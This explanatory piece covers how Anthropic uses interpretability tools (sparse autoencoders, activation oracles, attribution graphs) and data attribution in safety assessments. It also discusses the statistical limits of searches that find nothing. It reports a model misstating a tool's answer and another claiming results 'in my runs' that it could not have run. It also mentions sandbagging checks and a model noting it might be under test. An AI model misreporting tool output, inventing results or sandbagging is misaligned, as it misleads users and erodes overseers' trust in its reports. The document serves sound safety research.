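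Anthropic does use white-box evidence (evidence from inside the model) in its wider safety assessments. Before releasing Opus 4.6, staff used sparse autoencoders, an "activation oracle" that turns activations into written explanations, and attribution graphs, which trace connections between features within the model rather than links to its training data.

In one case, a tool returned a wrong answer, 492, to a mathematics problem, and the model reported that the tool had returned the right answer, 491. Some features related to deception were active, so staff investigated whether the model was deliberately misleading the user. An attribution graph showed that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's. This explained where the number came from, but it did not fully settle how to interpret the behaviour, because features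 related to deception did become active after the model gave the answer.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applied a tool similar to the activation oracle to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged. In one, the model claimed that a new version of a game program had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run the program. The tool's explanations described the result as invented. Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in the flagged transcripts as a whole. This analysis examined the model's conduct. Anthropic checked separately for sandbagging on dangerous-capability evaluations, using only transcripts.

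Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview already lists the evaluation of training environments and the monitoring of training data among its safety evidence. In the cases that Anthropic describes in detail, people and classifiers reviewed the data. Data attribution could add estimates of each example's influence on the model.

### When a search finds nothing

One argument for white-box methods is that behavioural tests can miss rare behaviours. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test runs to characterise, and calls this an inherent limitation. Its automated audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 investigations. If a behaviour appeared in one investigation in 10,000, the audit would have a 66% chance of missing it. With suitable text, a gradient search doesn't require the model to display the behaviour.

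The sceptics' most serious worry is that people will read an incomplete inventory as proof that a capability is absent, since a list with hundreds of entries may look thorough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has an unknown dangerous capability, and that a search would find it 20% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.2%. If the search would find it 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Nobody has measured this detection rate for real dangerous capabilities, so nobody knows how much reassurance to take from a search that finds nothing.

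Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports a preferred claim about the data, even after other methods gave negative results. A developer could guard against suspicion of doing this by naming its methods in advance and publishing all their results.

Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 is a good example of how to report an inconclusive search. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment and stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. A developer whose inventory lists no dangerous skills should be equally cautious unless it knows how often its method detects dangerous skills that are present.
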